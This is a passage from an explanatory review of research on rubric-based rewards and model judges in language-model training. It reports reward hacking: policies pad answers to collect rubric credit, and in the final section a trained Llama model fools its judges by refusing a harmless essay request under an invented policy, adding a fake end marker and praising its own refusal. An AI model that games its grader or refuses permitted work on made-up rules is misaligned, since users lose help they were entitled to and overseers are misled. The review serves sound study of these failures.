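*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this effect in medical advice. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on the usual weighted sum and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of doctors' criteria, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care.

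| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Grouped criteria with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

After training on the weighted sum, answers were four times as long. The model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria. Cutting answers by 42% didn't improve appropriateness, which suggests that length alone wasn't the cause. However, the shortened answers were presumably still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

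The incentive was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases, naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

To fix this, they sort the criteria into two to five groups and give credit for a group only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In the rice example, the first four criteria could form one group worth 6 points, and the four extras could form another worth 4. The short answer would still get 0.6, but the long answer, which lacks the cooling advice, would drop to 0.4. Grouping the medical criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the lost appropriateness. The version in the table also gives each group a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that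 cancels the group's points.

Grouping protects the important advice, but it doesn't remove the reward for padding. The long rice answer that includes everything would still score 1.0. The medical model trained with grouped criteria also remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

The damage appeared in medical answers but not in writing. Two model judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of comparisons, but they almost always preferred the trained model's writing. Breadth may do less harm in writing than in medical answers, or model judges may fail to detect the harm in writing. No people compared the texts, so either explanation is possible.

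Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of such failures. One is a judge that gives credit too easily, for example when an answer meets only half of a two-part criterion. They trained a model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had three stronger models check its verdicts. On medical requests, the share of newly credited criteria that all three rejected rose from 39% early in training to 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

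The other cause is an incomplete rubric, and a stronger judge didn't fix that. Strong judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while strong judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

Training with rubric rewards can make answers shorter or longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training shortened the average answer from 683 tokens to 364. In *QUBRIC* (2026), answers grew from about 14,000 characters to 22,000 during training, and hedging more than doubled. When the researchers redesigned the requests and rubrics together, answers stayed much shorter but still grew from about 3,000 characters to 5,000, a slightly larger percentage increase.

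### Making the criteria sharper

A rubric also has to tell a very good answer from a good one. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that mistakes about the best answers do the most damage in training. This follows from the formula for the ideal end point of training, in which an answer's probability grows with exp(score/β). If the grader's scores for the starting model's answers are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and β is 0.1, then 63% of the trained model's answers will come from the grader's top tenth and less than 1% from the bottom half. Ranking the other answers well therefore does little to make up for mistakes in the top tenth.

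The method shows GPT-4.1 two strong answers to a request, asks how they differ, and has it add or revise rubric criteria to reflect the difference. In a medical example, two answers tied until GPT-4.1 added a criterion about urgent brain imaging. The table shows how often a model trained on each kind of rubric beat Qwen3-8B.

| Training | General requests | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating strong answers, no rubric | 35.9% | 25.8% | 26.0% |
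| First draft of the rubric | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Revised with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Revised with one pair of great answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Revised with four varied pairs of great answers | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

On general and health requests, training with first-draft rubrics worked less well than simply imitating good examples, so using a rubric isn't always better. Revising the rubrics helped in every case and delayed over-optimisation, though win rates still fell eventually.

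GPT-4.1 wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so the gains show that GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers. Zhang and colleagues chose this design to keep differences in taste out of the experiment. Even so, the best rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference between two strong answers less than half the time. That isn't necessarily worse than guessing, because the researchers counted ties as errors.

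Few of the revisions addressed style. Among changes to the health rubrics, 4.4% removed redundancy and 0.5% concerned tone or communication. GPT-4.1 wrote the first draft under instructions to include everything a perfect response would contain, but to avoid rubrics made up only of "the response mentions A" criteria.

People can write more careful criteria. For *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each of 1,000 requests, mostly for business writing and planning. They tested each criterion by grading an answer by hand and checking that a model judge agreed. They then edited the answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as alliteration until the expert defined the term more narrowly.

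Training a four-billion-parameter model on these rubrics raised the share of criteria it met on new requests by 15.5 percentage points. The test of changing an answer to flip the verdict would also work for padding. An expert could add a useless paragraph and see whether the score falls.

Rubric criteria can also overlap and so count the same quality twice. *Writer-R1* (Zhao, Zu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a model propose 15 to 20 qualities for each writing request, then merge them into five to eight. The model being trained receives this rubric before it writes. On WritingBench, scored here from 0 to 1, scores rose from 0.681 to 0.863 for a four-billion-parameter model and from 0.713 to 0.871 for an eight-billion-parameter model.

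This put the smaller of the two ahead of Kimi K2, a much larger model. WritingBench also grades each text against criteria made for the request, so a model trained to meet such criteria has an advantage that may not reflect better prose. Zhao and colleagues report that other evaluators, including four human experts, also found an improvement.

### Learning rubrics from expert writing

All of these rubrics start from someone's idea of a good answer. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Meta, instead looks for criteria that score expert human writing higher than AI writing.

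The researchers first tested ordinary graders. They took well-written computer science papers, removed one section from each (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion), and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of about the same length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original in both orders, and preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judge used a standard rubric that a model had generated for the paper, the AI version won 100% of the time.

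These percentages match 33, 44 and 52 out of 52, and the researchers developed their method on a small collection of 52 sections. If the percentages come from that collection, the lowest could be luck, but the other two couldn't. The comparison also assumes that the published section is better, which no reader checked.

The standard rubrics listed the claims, methods and results that a section should convey, so they rewarded sections that summarized the whole paper. If a human author left a detail out of the abstract because it belonged in the methods section, the author lost points.

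To correct this, the researchers didn't edit each rubric. They revised the instructions that a model follows when it writes rubrics, in a loop:

1. A model reads the instructions and a paper with one section missing, and writes four to six weighted criteria for that section.
2. A judge scores the human section and an AI section from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program averages the scores and lowers the result if a section is much longer or shorter than the original.
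3. The program subtracts the AI section's score from the human section's score to get the gap.
4. Another model, Kimi K2.6, reads the instructions, the scores and the judge's reasons, and rewrites the instructions to widen the gap.

Kimi had to keep the instructions to about 1,600 words, so it couldn't just keep adding requirements. The researchers also told it to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells".

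They tested the instructions on 20 sections from five papers that Kimi hadn't seen. The gap started at −4.2, became positive in the fourth round and peaked at +2.76 in the fifth. The average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 while the AI score fell from 7.6 to 2.7, so the rubrics mostly learned to mark AI writing down. (Those final averages differ by only 2.3, so they probably come from a different round.)

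The instructions from the best round suggest four criteria.

| What the rubric rewards | Weight |
|---|---|
| Including only what belongs in this section | 35–40% |
| Choosing the points that matter most for the section | 25–30% |
| Concise sentences without filler or repetition | 15–20% |
| Precise details where the section needs them | 10–15% |

If a section includes even one small detail that belongs in another section, its first score is limited to 5 out of 10. This removes the reward for breadth, but some of the rules about what belongs in each section are questionable. An abstract is not allowed to describe methods or give exact results, though many good abstracts do both. A related-work section is not allowed to mention the authors' own method, though readers often want to know how it differs from earlier ones.

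### Results for papers, stories and encyclopedia articles

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, on about 2,240 sections from 561 papers. They call the method reinforcement learning from expert-aligned rubrics, or RL-XAR. After one round of training, they learned a second set of rubrics by comparing human writing with the trained model's output, and trained on both sets. They learned a third set the same way but used it only for testing.

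Every request included a target length. Without one, models wrote up to two or three times as much as the human author, and this tended to raise their rubric scores.

The table shows the results, scaled so that the human originals score 10. The judge was GPT-5.6, which was not used in the training.

| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
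| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 | 8.5 |

The researchers rank writers by their lowest score, which puts the trained model first. On the third set, the only one it hadn't trained on, it tied with Claude Opus 5.5. That is still impressive for a model of its size, especially because the researchers designed that set to find its faults.

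A single round of training would have been much less convincing, because it improved only one of the three scores. The score on the first set of rubrics rose from 8.1 to 11.0, but the score on the second fell from 10.4 to 7.0 and the score on the third stayed at 8.4.

In the story task, the model read about 2,500 words from a novel by a Nobel laureate or an early Pulitzer winner and wrote the next 300 or so. In the Wikipedia task, it wrote a section of an article that editors had rated highly. Each task had only one round of training. The test used the same kind of learned rubrics as the training, but a different judge.

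| Writer | Stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B after RL-XAR | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.8 | 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 | 4.4 | 8.9 |

The story score nearly tripled, but it comes from only one round and could be as misleading as the first-round score for papers. Li and colleagues suggest that training helped less on Wikipedia because the model or the judge was too weak. Another possible reason is that an encyclopedia section requires facts, and a rubric can't supply facts that a mid-sized model doesn't know.

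People compared the trained model with the untrained one on two of the three tasks, without knowing which text came from which model.

| Task | Readers | Preferred the trained model | Preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections | The study's authors, judging sections of their own papers | 16 | 2 |
| Stories | The study's authors | 19 | 1 |
| Wikipedia | None | – | – |

Neither result is likely to be due to chance. But the readers had developed the method and knew which kinds of fault it was meant to remove, so they may have recognised the trained model's work or looked for those faults. They complained that the untrained model crammed the whole paper into each section and used clichéd similes in its stories. The tests don't show whether readers would prefer the trained model to Claude Opus 5.5, or how close it came to the human originals.

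### Quality or human authorship?

The loop rewards any criterion that separates human writing from AI writing, even if it has nothing to do with quality. An AI detector such as Pangram would produce a large gap between the scores for human and AI writing without judging the prose.

Li and colleagues tested this by dividing human papers into three groups by writing quality. The best group's sections beat GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points, the middle group's by 0.95 and the weakest group's by 0.37. A grader that only detected human authorship should not give better papers a larger lead. But a language model, Muse Spark 1.1, rated the papers' quality elsewhere in the study and probably did here too, so the result may only show that two models agree. Even the weakest human group beat GPT-5.6, which could mean that human authorship earns some points by itself.

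The second set of rubrics is a clearer sign that the criteria depend on whose writing they were designed to mark down. The researchers developed this set against their own trained model, and GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored above the human originals on it. If the loop had found a general standard of expert writing, the human originals should have scored highest on each new set.

The story rubrics also missed differences that a detector would easily find. Human sentences averaged 17 words, the untrained model's 13 and the trained model's 27. The trained model wrote about half as many paragraphs as the human authors. When the researchers added a separate reward for matching human sentence lengths, paragraphing and punctuation, the average sentence fell to 20 words, but the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The score therefore didn't reflect a change that many readers would notice, which also means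 it wasn't simply a measure of how human the style was.

The rubrics therefore seem to capture some real faults, especially the habit of putting everything into every section, and some quirks of the models in the experiment. A fairer test would compare two versions of a paper by the same author, such as an early draft and the published version. The published version should score higher if the rubrics measure quality, but about the same as the draft if they only detect human authorship.

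### Refreshing a weak grader with expert feedback

Li and colleagues learned new rubrics when the old ones no longer revealed faults. Ye and Benton studied a similar fix, in which an expert corrects the grader during training. They used a stronger language model as the expert, so their results show how well a weak model can learn a stronger model's taste.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word stories and graded them, while Claude Opus 4.1 served as the expert. Training directly on Claude's scores raised those scores by 39 points out of 100. Training on Qwen's own grades produced only 8% of that gain before over-optimisation began.

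To do better, the researchers paused every 50 steps and had Claude grade about 100 new stories. They updated the weak grader in one of two ways. In the first, if Claude's scores had fallen, they collected fresh feedback and Claude wrote a new rubric after comparing its own assessments with the weak grader's. In the second, they fine-tuned the weak grader at fixed intervals, whether or not scores had fallen, to reproduce Claude's full assessments, including the reasons.

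| Grader for the stories | Expert assessments | Share of the possible gain | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak grader, no updates | Only for checking | 8% | 3 |
| Weak grader with updated rubrics | About 3,000 | Up to 35% | 14 |
| Fine-tuned grader, less data | Roughly 7,500 | About 80% | 31 |
| Fine-tuned grader, more data | Roughly 50,000 | 100% | 39 |
| Expert scores everything | Roughly 150,000 | 100% | 39 |

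The last three figures for assessments are estimates from the savings that Ye and Benton report.

The rubrics helped mainly the first time. After that, the weak grader gave nearly everything a high score, and new rubrics hardly changed its judgement. In a second experiment, where Claude Haiku 4.5 planned research and Opus 4.5 was the expert, grading with rubrics recovered about 35% of the gain, no better than the 39% recovered without them. Fine-tuning recovered the full gain with a tenth of the expert assessments.

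The grader needed the reasons in the feedback. A grader trained only to predict Claude's scores, on as much data as the largest fine-tuning run used, began to fail within 200 steps of every update. A score of 60 doesn't show whether a story lost points for its ending or its dialogue, so a grader may learn to predict scores from something irrelevant, such as length.

Even the cheapest of these methods would be expensive with human experts. If reading a story and writing an assessment takes ten minutes, 3,000 assessments take 500 hours and 50,000 take more than 8,000. Assessments would also vary more between people than between repeated judgments by Claude. Model judges often rate AI prose above human prose, so a 39-point gain with Claude as the judge doesn't show that people would enjoy the stories more. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice.

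### Judges that reason before they score

A grader might also be harder to fool if it thinks for longer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta and Yale, tested this with another stand-in for the expert, the open model gpt-oss-120b. The researchers trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some by scoring immediately and others by reasoning first. They then used these judges to train three policies and had gpt-oss-120b check the results.

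Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges eventually got close to the maximum score from those judges, while the scores they got from the expert model fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Rubrics from the expert model didn't prevent it either, although they made a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter judge more accurate on a fixed test. Its agreement with the expert model rose from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect agreement.

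An 8-billion-parameter judge that reasoned scored 89.3 on the same test, slightly below the judge with rubrics. Yet in training, the expert model's scores kept rising along with the reasoning judge's. A judge's score on fixed answers is therefore a poor guide to how easily a policy can learn to exploit it. Judges were easier to game if their reasoning was shorter or if they had not learned to reason from the expert model's own examples.

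The high scores came from another kind of gaming. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models being trained, had learned to refuse requests. When asked for a 350-word essay about good habits, it replied that platform policy forbade such essays. It then added a marker to suggest that the answer had ended, a note praising its own refusal, and an invented policy banning exactly what the user had asked for. The trick worked on the expert model, even after the researchers added warnings about it to that model's instructions.

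The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative-writing section of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this small Llama model's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which put the model ahead of Gemini 2.5. The model scored only 39% on difficult requests of other kinds, but another version, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86% on those requests, nearly equal to OpenAI's o3.

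Reasoning thus protected the judge from tricks that worked on simpler judges, but with enough training a small policy learned one that worked on much stronger models too. The researchers discovered it by reading about 100 of the outputs, though a person who had asked for an essay would have noticed it after reading one.
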